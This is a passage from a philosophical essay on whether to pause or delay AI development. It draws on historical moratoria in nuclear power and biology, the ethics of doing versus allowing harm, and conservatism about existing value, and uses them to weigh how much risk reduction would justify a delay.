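He also argues that a very long pause would probably require a worldwide police state, because training AI keeps getting cheaper and any country that broke the agreement could become enormously rich. This is in tension with his prediction that a pause would last, since a pause that is harder to enforce is more likely to collapse. He can reply that governments would do great damage by trying to enforce it. If that damage makes a permanent pause worth −10 instead of 0, the threshold in the original example drops from 71 to about 36 percent.

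The history of nuclear power supports part of his argument. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended some of its nuclear programme for what it said would be three months, and the suspension became part of a plan to close every plant. The United States had no formal moratorium, but regulators kept adding requirements, and nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990. American officials predicted in 1973 that nuclear plants would supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000, but the plants have supplied about a fifth since the late 1980s.

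None of this required a police state, so nuclear power counts against Barnett's claim about enforcement, but it supports his claim that a valuable technology can stall for decades. It is an imperfect guide to AI because countries that built fewer reactors could burn coal or gas instead, and their neighbours didn't become vastly richer by building more. If Barnett is right about how much money AI could make, governments would be under much more pressure to restart AI development.

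Nuclear power also illustrates the opposite problem, committing too early. Gans cites research showing that military needs shaped the early choice of reactor designs, which then became hard to change even though other designs might have been safer or more efficient. The industry lost other options when construction stalled.

### Pauses in biology

Barnett acknowledges that some moratoria end quickly. In 1974, a group of scientists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different sources. According to *Trust in Science*, the request covered two types of experiment, including putting genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins into DNA that can copy itself. The pause was meant to last until an international conference had assessed the risks (*Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*). The conference took place at Asilomar on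 24–27 February 1975 (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). Participants replaced most of the moratorium with rules that matched the level of containment to the estimated risk.

The American government's pause on funding gain-of-function research lasted longer. This research can make a virus more dangerous or easier to spread, usually to study how a pandemic might start. On 17 October 2014, the government stopped funding such work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, after officials wrote a procedure for reviewing risky proposals, according to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017).

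A second pause began in May 2025, when President Trump ordered officials to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research until they had a safer policy, and gave them 120 days to produce one (Axios, *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research*, 2025). The order came one day before earlier rules were due to take effect (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). Officials missed the deadline (Reason, 2025) and released the policy on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months late. It bans federal support for this research (NIH, *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026).

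The first two pauses ended after people had completed an achievable task, holding a conference in one case and writing a review procedure in the other. Nobody had to prove that the research was safe. But the 2025 pause had a similar condition, and officials met it by writing a policy that contained a ban. An achievable condition makes it more likely that somebody will decide whether to continue, but it doesn't determine what they decide. Germany's suspension also had a planned length, but that didn't bring the plants back permanently.

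Even moratoria that seem permanent can break down. Barnett lists the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests among those that became indefinite, because a treaty made it law in 1963. Before the treaty, however, the Soviet Union resumed testing, and in 1961 it set off the most powerful bomb ever detonated.

A few cases chosen to make a point can't show how often pauses become permanent, but they suggest that *q* is well above zero and well below one, and that it depends on how a pause is designed. The scientists who asked for the 1974 pause worked in the field, and they limited it to particular experiments. An AI pause that ended on a fixed date unless legislators renewed it would probably be easier to end than one that required proof of safety before it could be lifted.

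### When the ban is the irreversible choice

Option value can also count against a permanent ban, because the ban would end the chance to learn from using the technology. Suppose people already use a technology and could withdraw it at any time, but legislators are considering a ban that nobody could repeal. The technology has a 60 percent chance of being good, with the same yields as before, so its expected yield is −2 a period. The ordinary calculation favours the ban, which is worth 0, over two more periods of use, which are worth −4. But if one more period of use would reveal whether the technology is harmful, continuing for that period and then deciding whether to stop is worth −2 + 6 = 4.

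Neither supporters nor opponents of delay can therefore assume that option value favors their side. A supporter who wants time to learn should say what people will learn during the pause and what result would lead her to end it. If she expects to learn nothing, waiting is worth only 1 in the example, while even irreversible deployment is worth 2. An opponent who expects to fix problems as they appear should say who could withdraw the technology and how quickly. A company can stop selling access to a chatbot but can't recall a model that people have downloaded.

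## Doing harm, allowing harm and preventing a rescue

Option value matters to people who judge choices only by their consequences. A different objection to the strong form of the symmetry assumption is that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. If so, a company that released a deadly technology would need a better justification than a company that held back a cure, even if the same number of people died.

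Whether this view is correct depends on how causing a death differs from allowing one, and on why that difference should matter. The experiments on omission bias can't settle either question.

### Why causing a death might be worse

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a case by the philosopher Frances Kamm. You are driving five people to hospital for an antidote, because poisonous snakes will soon reach the town. A healthy person is blocking the road, and you will arrive too late unless you drive over him. Kamm thinks driving over him would be wrong, and most readers probably agree. Loss aversion can't explain the judgement, because all six people stand to lose their lives.

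Philippa Foot explained such judgements by looking at the sequence of events that ends in harm. Someone who starts the sequence, or keeps it going when it would have stopped, does harm. Someone who fails to stop it, or who removes an obstacle that would have stopped it, only allows harm. Her distinction differs from the one between acting and not acting, since an actor spoils a play by not turning up, and a donor may let a child starve by ringing her lawyer to cancel a payment.

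Foot thought that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it because our rights against interference are generally stronger than our rights to help. Warren Quinn defended this ranking by arguing that if other people were allowed to kill you whenever they would gain more than you would lose, your body would in effect belong to the community. Frances Howard-Snyder objected that this doesn't pick out anything special about rights against interference, since we could just as well give priority to rights concerning the upper half of the body.

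Fiona Woollard argues that your body and belongings are yours only if you have two kinds of protection. Other people mustn't damage them, and other people's needs mustn't oblige you to use them whenever you could help. The first protection forbids doing harm, and the second permits allowing it. This improves on Quinn's account by explaining why the line between doing and allowing harm falls where it does. However, a review, *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), argues that her account seems to miss some clear cases of doing harm.

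Shelly Kagan doubted that anyone could draw the line between doing and allowing harm in a way that both fits our judgements and matters morally. On one test, you merely allow a death if it would have happened without you. This test wrongly implies that a king who lets his younger brother starve has killed him, because the brother would have inherited the throne and lived if the king had never existed. Testing instead whether the death would have happened if you had behaved differently removes the distinction altogether, because someone who watches a stranger drown could also have behaved differently and saved him.

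In another of Howard-Snyder's examples, a Gestapo officer tortures a prisoner to death, but if he had stayed home sick, a colleague would have done the same thing at the same time. The officer still plainly killed the prisoner. Similarly, a company that releases a deadly AI system can't excuse itself by saying that a rival was about to release one too.

Jonathan Bennett proposed that you do harm if most of the ways you could have behaved would have avoided it, and allow harm if most of them wouldn't have. If you pour salt on a slug, nearly anything else you might have done would have spared it. Bennett concluded that the distinction has no moral importance in itself, since it is hard to see why the number of alternatives should matter. He thought killing seems worse than letting die because it is usually easier to avoid.

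Bennett's definition has strange results, though. If an assassin has a partner who will shoot the victim should he hesitate, most of the things the assassin could do would end in the victim's death. He therefore seems to count as merely allowing the death when he pulls the trigger. Bennett may have shown only that the distinction as he defines it is unimportant.

If the ordinary distinction between doing and allowing harm does matter, it can greatly affect a company's decision. Suppose waiting a year means that 0.75 percent of people die whom AI would have saved. If we count only the deaths of people alive today, and count them equally, the wait is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of AI killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. If a death the company causes counts ten times as much as one it allows, the threshold falls to 0.075 percentage points.

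The factor of ten is arbitrary, and not every defender of the distinction would accept a multiplier. Quinn, for example, thought that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, but that an unjustified killing and an unjustified failure to save someone can be equally bad. Still, any version of the distinction that gives extra weight to causing deaths will make companies more cautious about release.

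### When someone stops a rescue

The calculation is different for a government. If it permits a release, a company may kill people, but the government may only have allowed those deaths. If it imposes a pause, it actively stops other people from helping the sick.

Philosophers have studied simpler cases of this kind. In one by Jeff McMahan, a man jumps from a burning building and a firefighter puts a net under him, but the man's enemy pulls the net away and the man dies. In another, you learn that because of a misunderstanding your accountant is about to give a tenth of your income to save people in a poor village, and you phone to stop him. The enemy seems to have killed someone and you seem only to have let people die, though both of you removed something that would have saved lives.

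According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McMahan's explanation depends on who provided the help, whether it needs anything more from that person, and whether it is already working. If you stop your own help, you merely allow harm if the help needed more from you or hadn't started to work. The money for the village was yours and hadn't been spent. The net was part of the rescue, and the enemy had no part in providing it.

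Matthew Hanser thinks that preventing someone from being saved belongs in a third category, apart from killing and letting die. He regards it as a way of doing harm, but morally equivalent to letting die if other things are equal. Stopping the rescue is worse if the resources the victim needs belong to somebody else. Hanser also requires that the rescue was actually going to happen. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland have a third category too, removing a barrier to harm, which they rank between doing and allowing harm. They think we should give up more to avoid removing a barrier than to avoid merely allowing harm, and more still to avoid doing harm.

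### Four ways to delay a cure

Suppose a cure for a fatal disease is a year away. It might arrive late because the only scientist who could find it retires, a funder declines to give her a grant, her employer stops work on the project, or the state forbids the project even though everyone involved wants to continue.

The table applies the theories to these cases.

| Theory | Scientist, funder and firm | State |
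|---|---|---|
| Foot | Allow deaths by not stopping a disease they didn't start | Allows deaths by removing an obstacle to the disease |
| Quinn | Allow deaths, since they contribute by not doing something | Does harm, since it contributes by an action |
| Bennett | Allow deaths, since most other things they might have done wouldn't have produced the cure | Does harm, since most other laws would have let the cure arrive, but this is no worse than allowing it |
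| McMahan | Allow deaths, since the help was their own and unfinished | Does harm, since the help was someone else's |
| Hanser | Let patients die | Prevents a rescue, which is worse than letting die because the project isn't the state's |
| Barry and Øverland | Allow deaths | Enables deaths, which is worse than allowing and better than doing |
| Woollard | Allow deaths by keeping back what is theirs | Probably allows deaths, since the patients don't own the missing cure |

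All seven theories treat the scientist, the funder and the firm alike, so a voluntary pause by one company is comparatively easy to justify, with some exceptions. For example, a firm that remotely disabled a medical AI system that hospitals were already running on their own computers would be doing harm under McMahan's test, because the system was working and needed nothing more from the firm.

The theories disagree about the state, and small changes to the case can alter the answer. If the state had paid for the whole project, it would be withdrawing its own help, like the person who phones her accountant. If the cure were only a hope, it would be hard to meet Hanser's condition that the rescue was going to happen. A ban on shipping a finished medicine is therefore much more like removing the net than a ban on training an AI system that might one day help to find a medicine would be.

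With the same factor of ten, the classification changes how much a year's delay has to reduce the risk.

| Who decides, and how the deaths count | Smallest reduction in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| A company: release causes deaths, delay allows them | 0.075 points |
| A government: permitting release and imposing a pause both only allow deaths | 0.75 points |
| A government: permitting release allows deaths, imposing a pause causes them | 7.5 points |

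The distinction between doing and allowing harm therefore does not always favour delay. It favours caution by the people who build a technology, but it can also be a strong reason for a government not to stop them.

### Barnett's surgeon and the retired scientist

In 2026, another commenter on the forum version of Bostrom's timing paper objected to Barnett's use of the word "harm" to describe what a pause would do to patients.

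1. If somebody stops a cure from being developed and a patient dies for lack of it, the patient has lost her life, whether or not we call this a forgone benefit.
2. Someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head and stops an operation harms the patient.
3. Someone who merely chooses not to advance medicine is in a different position, because he doesn't block anyone else.
4. A pause blocks AI companies by force, as the gunman blocks the surgeon.
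5. A pause that delays cures therefore harms the patients who die waiting.

His opponent reasoned differently.

1. A policy that does harm has to meet a higher standard than one that fails to avert harm.
2. We can tell which is which partly from whom people hold responsible. A cancer patient can sue a factory whose chemicals made her ill, but not a scientist who retired a year before finding the cure, or an agency that refused the grant.
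3. Force doesn't explain the difference. A surgeon who walks out in the middle of an operation harms the patient without forcing anybody. Someone who forces a scientist to retire harms the scientist, but not the people her discoveries might have helped.
4. Patients have no right to the results of scientists' work, unless the public has already paid for it.
5. A pause is like the forced retirement, so the disease kills the patients and the pause only fails to save them.

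The opponent is right that people can do harm without using force. But the surgeon who walks out had accepted responsibility for a particular patient, so the example doesn't show that force is irrelevant when somebody blocks a rescue. The forced retirement is a better example. It seems to differ from the gunman's case mainly because the scientist's discovery is distant and uncertain, and her future patients are unknown. If she had the finished cure in her bag and someone stopped her at the hospital door, Barnett's description would fit.

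The evidence from lawsuits is weaker. Courts may refuse to hear a claim because the loss is hard to trace or because they don't want to supervise governments, and neither reason shows that nobody did wrong. Barnett replied that he was asking whether the deaths were a harm we should try to reduce, not whether anyone could sue. His opponent could accept this, and did concede that anyone who dies suffers a harm. The deaths then count fully against the pause, which is all that the weak form of the symmetry assumption requires. Barnett needs more than this to show that a pause wrongs the patients as the gunman does.

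He also can't apply the distinction between doing and allowing harm to only one side. If causing deaths is especially bad, that counts against releasing an AI system that might kill people as well as against blocking one that might cure them.

Barnett's surgeon endangers nobody except the patient, who presumably agreed to the operation. Kamm's driver is a closer comparison. If a police officer stops the car before it hits the person in the road, the five passengers die without their antidote. The officer has forcibly prevented a rescue, but he hasn't wronged the passengers, because the driver had no right to save them that way. So whether a pause wrongs patients depends on whether the company had a right to impose the risk. If it didn't, the highest threshold in the table doesn't apply, even if preventing an innocent rescue is as bad as killing.

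An ordinary ambulance also puts pedestrians at some risk, and nobody may block it for that reason. So the size of the risk matters, and even Barnett's estimate of about a 4 percent chance of human extinction is far higher than the risk an ambulance poses to anyone it passes. He could answer that AI would also benefit most of the people it endangered, whereas the ambulance does not benefit the person in the road. That difference is real, but a surgeon may not operate on someone who refuses, even when the operation would probably lengthen her life.

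### Can a government merely allow a death?

The discussion so far has treated the government as only allowing the deaths that a company causes. Sunstein and Vermeule (2006), in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, argue that governments can't defend themselves by saying they only allowed deaths. For the sake of argument, they accept an estimate from a then-recent study that each execution prevents about eighteen murders. On that estimate, a government that gives up executions has chosen laws under which more innocent people die. It can't say that it simply failed to act, because it must have some set of laws.

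Sunstein and Vermeule also argue that the best reasons for excusing individuals who fail to help don't apply to officials. People who do harm usually have worse characters than people who fail to help, but this is of little use in judging which policy is better. A general duty to help would leave individuals little freedom to live their own lives, but officials can't complain that protecting the public restricts their liberty. Sunstein and Vermeule say it would be farcical for an absolute monarch who had written all the laws on murder to claim a private person's freedom not to get involved when her subjects kill each other.

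On this view, a government chooses between a world with a pause and a world without one, and is responsible for the deaths in either. It can't avoid that responsibility by blaming the patients' deaths on disease or the deaths in an AI disaster on the company.

In *No, capital punishment is not morally required*, Steiker accepts the general premise that governments are a special kind of moral agent, but objects to extending it from civil regulation to criminal punishment. She argues that an execution is a deliberate killing, while a government that doesn't execute murderers only risks or foresees further murders. She adds that punishment can be unjust in ways that other killings aren't. *Killing in Good Conscience* objects more broadly that the same reasoning would justify other injustices by the state as well as executions.

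Steiker's reply doesn't support treating a pause and a release differently, because restricting AI is regulation, and a government isn't trying to kill anybody whether it pauses AI or permits it. She seems to grant that governments can't appeal to the distinction between doing and allowing harm when they regulate. If that's right, the strong form of the symmetry assumption holds for governments even if it fails for individuals.

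In *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State*, Lee thinks that Sunstein and Vermeule attacked the wrong distinction. They may have shown that a state always acts, but someone who acts can still merely allow harm, as the donor who cancels her payment does. Lee also objects that Sunstein and Vermeule seem committed to saying that the government killed people by repealing the national speed limits in 1995. A later study attributed 12,545 road deaths over the next ten years to the repeal.

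Yet Lee doubts that the state can rely on the distinction between doing and allowing harm either, because it has a duty to protect its citizens. He imagines a prison guard who offers to free five children if a prisoner called Sophie shoots another prisoner. Perhaps she must refuse if the children are strangers, but this is much less clear if they are her own. Lee thinks a government's relationship to its citizens is closer to that of a parent. But he says that even a father may not kill someone to get organs for his five dying children. A duty to protect people can therefore weaken the distinction without removing it.

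This seems more plausible than dropping the distinction for governments altogether. A government owes protection both to citizens who are ill and to citizens whom AI might kill, so it needs a good reason for accepting either group's deaths. It owes foreigners less protection, and Lee thinks the distinction matters most between strangers. A state that built a dangerous AI system itself would therefore need an especially strong justification for the risk it imposed on other countries, and could not simply offset that risk against the cures those countries might receive.

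### The paralysis argument

Someone who gives extra weight to causing harm has to decide which effects of an action count as harm she has done. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) claim that this common view leads to absurd results once we count distant effects. Their argument requires only that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons to do an equal amount of good, not that doing harm is always forbidden.

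1. Almost any action may change who will be born. If you drive to a shop, you slightly delay other drivers. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a few milliseconds can determine which sperm fertilises the egg.
2. The people who are born as a result will affect others in turn. Some will cause fatal road accidents, and others will take the place of people who would have caused them. Over centuries, your trip will probably cause many deaths and prevent many others, and you have no reason to expect more of one than of the other.
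3. The deaths you cause count for more than the deaths you prevent.
4. If you stay at home, people will still die and others will still survive, but you will have allowed these things to happen instead of bringing them about.
5. You should therefore do as little as possible.

Suppose your trip to buy groceries causes 1,000 distant deaths and prevents 1,000 others, and that causing a death counts twice as much as preventing one. The trip's score is then 1,000 − 2,000 = −1,000. If you stay at home, you only allow the distant deaths and rescues that occur, and the score is 1,000 − 1,000 = 0. The value of the groceries can't make up the difference, and neither could saving a child's life on the way.

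MacAskill and Mogensen reject the idea of restoring the balance by also giving extra credit for doing good. In their example, there is one dose of a drug, which you can use to save one person or let somebody else use to save five. You should obviously let the five be saved, which suggests that doing good yourself isn't much more important than letting it happen.

The argument doesn't favour pausing a technology over releasing it, because a legislator who votes for a pause will change who is born, just as an engineer who finishes an AI system will. But it is a problem for anyone who opposes either a release or a pause because it would cause harm, since the principle behind that objection also seems to forbid everyday acts such as going shopping.

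MacAskill and Mogensen consider the reply, due to James Lenman, that we should ignore consequences nobody could foresee. They answer that no fixed level of probability can separate the effects we may ignore from the rest. You might reasonably press a button that has a tiny chance of killing one person if doing so brings a small benefit, but you should think again if you learn it has the same chance of killing a million. This is a good point, and useful to people who worry about unlikely catastrophes. But pressing a button with a known chance of killing a million people differs from taking a trip whose distant effects are as likely to be good as bad for everyone.

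*Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, a post on the EA Forum, suggests that we need a narrower idea of causing. The author's mother had a schoolteacher who no doubt affected when the author was conceived, but it would be odd to say that the teacher caused the birth. MacAskill and Mogensen describe a case that counts against some replies of this kind. A conjuror shows you a machine with millions of parts that nobody understands, and tells you that if you press a button on it, a man in the front row will die. If you press it, you have killed him, however complicated the mechanism. But here you know in advance who will die, which you never know about the distant effects of going shopping. The example shows that we can do harm through a long causal chain, but not that we do harm whenever such a chain ends in a death.

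Charlotte Unruh uses this difference in her reply. She argues that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it only when the action increases somebody's risk of harm, judged in advance. The distant effects of a trip to the shop don't increase anyone's risk in this sense, since each future person is as likely to gain from them as to lose. Releasing a dangerous AI system does increase people's risk, so her reply would remove the paralysis while still constraining the people who build such systems.

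MacAskill and Mogensen offer a counterexample to a closely related view. A town considers buying an automated ambulance that will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a greater number of patients on board. Buying it seems wrong to MacAskill and Mogensen, even though it might make everyone in the town safer overall. Whether this also counts against Unruh's view depends on which risk she means, because the ambulance lowers each person's total risk of dying but raises their risk of being run over. If raising the risk of being run over is enough for the constraint to apply, she can agree that the town shouldn't buy it.

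The same choice matters for an early launch of superintelligence. If only a person's total risk counts, the launch does no special wrong to an old person who would otherwise die soon, but it may wrong a young person who would be safer if it were delayed. If any new risk of being killed counts, the launch needs a special justification to both.

MacAskill and Mogensen prefer another solution. They argue that the distant harms of an action outweigh its benefits only if those benefits are small and short-term, so an action meant to improve the whole long-term future, such as by reducing the risk of human extinction, may still be permissible. They admit that this would be extraordinarily demanding, because nearly everything we did would have to serve future generations. Someone who accepted this solution would have started from a view that gives special weight to not doing harm, but would have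 to defend either a pause or a release mainly by its effects on the far future, much as Bostrom did in *Astronomical Waste*.

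## Conservatism about things of value that already exist

*Conservatism about value* is the view that there is reason to preserve existing valuable things even when better replacements are available. For example, if a museum burned a good painting to make room for a slightly better one, many visitors would be appalled, even though the collection had improved. If the view is correct, some preferences for the status quo are justified and therefore aren't status quo bias. Like the distinction between doing and allowing harm, it offers a reason for treating two options unequally, but it concerns what people would lose rather than how the loss comes about.

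### Cohen's case against upgrading

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something more valuable could replace it. He offers three grounds: people can value something as the particular thing it is, they can value it because of their own relationship to it, and they have to accept some things as given instead of reshaping everything to suit themselves. Cohen was a Marxist who firmly opposed Britain's Conservative Party. According to Michael Otsuka's *Editor's Preface* to a collection of Cohen's writings, he took up the subject after someone proposed that his Oxford college, All Souls, accept outside money.

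Most of Cohen's essay is about the first ground. Suppose a city happily destroys a fine statue so that a sculptor can reuse the material for a somewhat better one. He thinks the city has treated the old statue as a mere container for beauty. But if the statue was valuable for its own sake, the city has reason to regret destroying it, even though there is now more beauty in the world.

The reason to keep a valuable thing that already exists can be outweighed. Bader's (2013) review of Cohen's *Finding Oneself in the Other* proposes that *x* should be replaced with *y* only if *y* is better by more than an allowance that *x* gets for existing. Under this rule, if an old statue is worth 100 and the allowance is 20, a city should reject a replacement worth 115 and accept one worth 125.

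Cohen declined to say how big the allowance should be, because he thought philosophers cared more about which values matter than about how much weight each should get. Harry Brighouse (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, objected that how to weigh one value against another is a philosophical question too. He is right, and it is the main question for policy, since a tiny allowance would hardly ever change a decision about a technology that might do great good.

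The argument also has a gap, because caring about things themselves, and not just their value, doesn't commit anyone to preferring the things that already exist. In *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, Quigley (2024) builds on an example by Samuel Scheffler to describe a painter who cares about particular paintings and has no interest in the total amount of art. She might still destroy one of her old pictures to make a new one.

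### Nebel's defence of favouring the status quo

*Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel 2015) uses "status quo bias" more broadly than usual, to mean any tendency to prefer an option because it is the status quo. This lets Nebel ask whether the tendency is ever rational. He first considers subjective theories, which hold that our only reasons for a preference come from our other preferences. Objective theories hold that the options themselves can give us reasons.

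1. On a subjective theory, no preference is irrational just because of what it is a preference for. Someone who condemns favouring the status quo must therefore show that the preference is uninformed or arbitrary.
2. More information wouldn't always remove it. People favour the status quo even in experiments where they know as much about the alternatives. A critic could stipulate that ideally rational people ignore which option is the status quo, but that assumes the conclusion.
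3. The preference isn't arbitrary in the way that it would be to mind pain on every day except future Tuesdays. "What exists now" is no stranger a category than "what is good for me", and few people think self-interest irrational.
4. It may still seem arbitrary because nothing about the status quo counts in its favour. But a subjective theory can't make this complaint, since it denies that options give us reasons by themselves.
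5. An objective theory can make the complaint. However, Cohen's principle belongs to an objective theory, and it gives us a reason to favour the status quo whenever change would destroy something valuable.

The second step is too quick. Someone may want to judge road safety budgets purely by their results and then discover that the way the money is already divided influenced her judgment. She has failed by her own standards, and someone who holds a subjective theory can accept that. The argument works better for a person who, on reflection, is happy to favour what exists.

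Nebel then applies Cohen's principle to the reversal test. Someone who opposes both raising and lowering human intelligence can say that either change would damage existing ways of life, or a culture's understanding of itself. The test can't rule out harms like these, which come from change in any direction. Nebel calls this reply only a partial rescue, because the benefits of greater intelligence may be larger. The reply also seems weak against a very small rise, since it is hard to name a way of life that one extra IQ point would destroy.

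Cohen thought the reversal test didn't apply to his view, because Bostrom and Ord restricted it to judgements about consequences. Nebel answers that acting rightly can make an outcome better. If the only way to save two drowning strangers is to take your mother's lifebuoy, and you let them drown, the world may be better in one respect because you didn't kill her. Preserving a valuable thing could likewise improve an outcome, so conservatives can't avoid the test by saying their view isn't about consequences.

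### Four versions of the view

*Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel 2021) distinguishes Cohen's version of this conservatism from Scheffler's and adds Nebel's own. Quigley's version is a modified form of Scheffler's.

| Version | What there is reason to preserve | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Existential (Cohen) | Any existing thing that is valuable for its own sake | It seems to protect a pleasant sensation against a more pleasant one |
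| Attitudinal (Scheffler) | Valuable things that we ourselves value | It gives us no reason to save a beautiful planet that nobody knows about |
| Object-affecting (Nebel) | Things worth caring about for their own sake, when surviving is good for them | It is unclear whether anything can be good for a painting |
| Attachment (Quigley) | Things to which people have become attached through familiarity | People also become attached to bad things |

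Cohen's version also has a problem with restoring things that have been lost. Suppose scholars had a forgery of Aristotle's lost book on comedy, and could recover the original only by destroying the forgery. If the forgery has some value of its own, Cohen's principle gives a reason to keep it, because it exists, but no reason to bring back the original. Yet most people who dislike change would surely want the original.

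Nebel's version of conservatism is most convincing when applied to people. Living longer can be good for someone who already exists, but many philosophers deny that creating a person makes her better off than if she had never existed. If they are right, killing one person and creating another who is equally happy isn't an even exchange, because no gain to the second person makes up for the first person's loss. This version is close to a person-affecting view, but it may also cover ecosystems, friendships and works of art. Nebel leaves open which things it covers.

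Quigley starts instead from the psychological claim that people become attached to whatever they spend time with, including objects of no special value, such as Cohen's favourite pencil eraser. Breaking an attachment hurts, and that hurt counts as a harm like any other. Attachments to lost things fade slowly, which explains why people are keener to restore something lost last year than something lost long ago.

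A critic could reply that we should train ourselves out of such attachments. Drawing on Cohen's third ground, Quigley answers that someone who is always ready to exchange a spouse, home or career for a better one is likely to be miserable, so it is good to accept some of what one has. As an illustration, Quigley calls it moderate to treat familiar things as 1.2 times as valuable as they are, and indefensible to treat them as three times as valuable. On this account, conservatism doesn't conflict with producing the most value overall, because broken attachments count as losses.

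### Do the examples need a conservative principle?

Cohen relied on our reactions to imaginary cases, but other theories can explain many of these reactions. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that a thing's history can be part of its value. If an old statue stood through a siege, for example, a more beautiful new one might not be better overall. The paper adds that we may still have stronger reason to preserve historic things than to create value elsewhere.

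O'Brien (2021), in *Conservatism Reconsidered*, agrees that Cohen's cases don't favour his principle over ordinary views, and proposes a cleaner case. As Quigley describes it, the case compares two histories, each with an endless past and future. In the first, a valuable thing has always existed but ceases to exist at a certain moment. In the second, the same thing comes into existence at that moment and lasts for ever, so it exists for equally long in both. O'Brien argues that if you share Cohen's attitude you will prefer the second history, where nobody loses the thing, and that a wide range of other views can't explain this preference.

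The case is useful because neither history is the status quo, so an ordinary default effect can't explain the preference. Nor can a wish to have the valuable thing around in one's own future, because O'Brien supposes that the chooser lives alongside it for her whole life in both histories. But Quigley doubts that such an abstract judgement explains why people feel so strongly about replacing things, and sees nothing insane in caring only about how long the thing exists. That seems right. O'Brien's case may isolate a real conservative reason, but it gives little ground for thinking the reason is strong.

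### A bias turned into a principle?

*Against Conservatism About Value*, a blog post, objects that people are known to have an irrational preference for the status quo, and that conservatism amounts to following it. We would find the principle attractive even if it were false, so its attractiveness is poor evidence for it.

This weakens the evidence without showing that the principle is false. The bias and the principle also favour different things. The bias affected students' choice of municipal bonds, for instance, which no version of Cohen's principle protects. And people don't feel conservative about everything they own. In Nebel's example, you pick up a stranger's ten-dollar bill just as one of yours blows away to the stranger. Neither of you has anything to regret. If conservative intuitions came only from a general dislike of losing things, we would expect people to be more reluctant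 about this swap.

The objection to conservatism is stronger when people can choose what to call valuable. In 1985, Coca-Cola replaced its drink with a sweeter one that had done better in blind taste tests, and customers complained about losing the original. Nebel doubts that conservatism supports their complaint, since the old recipe wasn't valuable for its own sake, but notes that some might regard it as part of American culture. People could defend almost any habit this way. Nebel himself warns that people may use the principle to rationalise a preference they would have had anyway.

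### What happens when the status quo changes

Bader objects that a replacement acquires the same allowance as soon as it exists. Suppose the city ignores Cohen and replaces its statue, worth 100, with the one worth 115. Conservatives should oppose the replacement beforehand, but afterwards the new statue has its own allowance of 20, so they have no reason to want the old one back.

The rule can also preserve a mistake. The city should have chosen the statue worth 125 at the start. But once it has the one worth 115, switching would gain only 10, so under the rule it should keep the statue it has.

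Nebel answers that preferences can depend on a starting point without contradicting each other. A conservative prefers *x* to *y* while *x* exists and *y* to *x* while *y* exists, but never holds both preferences at once. Nor can a series of exchanges bring her back to where she started, because she accepts an exchange only if it brings a gain of more than 20. Her preferences are therefore coherent, but she still ends up with a statue worth 115 when she could have had one worth 125.

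Bader also asks whether existing bad things should get an extra penalty. If they did, an evil of −100 would count as −120, and replacing it with a new evil of −110 would look like progress. The new evil would then count as −130, so replacing it with one of −120 would look like progress too. Conservatives therefore need a reason to apply their bias only to good things. Nebel's later version provides one, because it says we have reason to preserve something when we care about it for its own sake, and we don't care about evils in that way.

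Chance often determines which good thing came first. Conservatives can accept this, since people also meet their spouses by chance and still have good reason not to replace them. In the Book of Job, God replaces Job's dead children with ten more, and few readers think this makes up for the loss. Injustice is a harder problem for conservatives than chance. Ancient Egypt had both pyramids and slavery, and Nebel thinks that in most such cases ending the injustice matters more than preserving the valuable thing.

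### What this means for delay

Most of this literature is about replacing one thing with another, which raises somewhat different questions from the pace of a technology. The table lists the conclusions these philosophers draw themselves separately from inferences that extend their principles.

| Application | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| There is some reason not to change human intelligence in either direction | Nebel |
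| Keeping the status quo can destroy something valuable, in which case conservatism may favour change | Nebel |
| If a replacement is inevitable, cherishing the old thing may or may not require postponing it | Bader, who leaves the question open |
| There is reason to slow a technology that would destroy existing people, practices or works | Inference |
| There is reason to speed up a technology without which existing people will die | Inference |
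| There is no evident reason to protect a trend or a rate of development | Inference |

The case for delay is clearest when a technology might kill everyone. Barnett suggests that AIs that replaced us might preserve most of the future's value. Even if they would, a conservative can object to the replacement, just as she would object to replacing Job's children. She also has a reason to slow a technology that kills nobody but ends a language, a craft or a way of life.

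But conservatism gives existing people the same protection when the threat is disease, since later births don't make up for the deaths of people whom AI would have saved. Extra weight for every living person applies equally to those who would die waiting and those who would die in a catastrophe, so it doesn't settle whether to wait. If only the lives of people now alive count, a year's delay must still reduce the risk by 0.75 percentage points to be justified.

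Practices and works may lower that threshold, since a catastrophe would destroy them and a year of ordinary deaths would not. If they matter half as much as all living people together, a catastrophe destroys 1.5 times as much value, and a reduction of 0.5 points is enough. If a successful AI would also end many existing practices, that is a further reason to wait.

Some versions of conservatism help Barnett more than others against the argument of *Astronomical Waste*. Multiplying the value of living people by 1.2 makes no practical difference against trillions of potential lives. Nebel's version helps more, because potential people don't gain from their own creation. Cohen extended his principle to future things that will exist whatever we do, but this doesn't help future generations much, since delaying a major technology would change who is born.

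Sometimes people can decide when a technology will replace a practice, but not whether it will. Bader wonders whether delay would then honour the old thing or slight the new one. On Cohen's view, both get extra weight if both are certain to exist, so there may be no conservative reason to prefer earlier or later replacement. Quigley's account gives a clearer answer, because delay spares people who are attached to the old practice now, and gradual change gives their attachments time to fade. This could justify waiting some years for the sake of the last generation of weavers, but not indefinitely.

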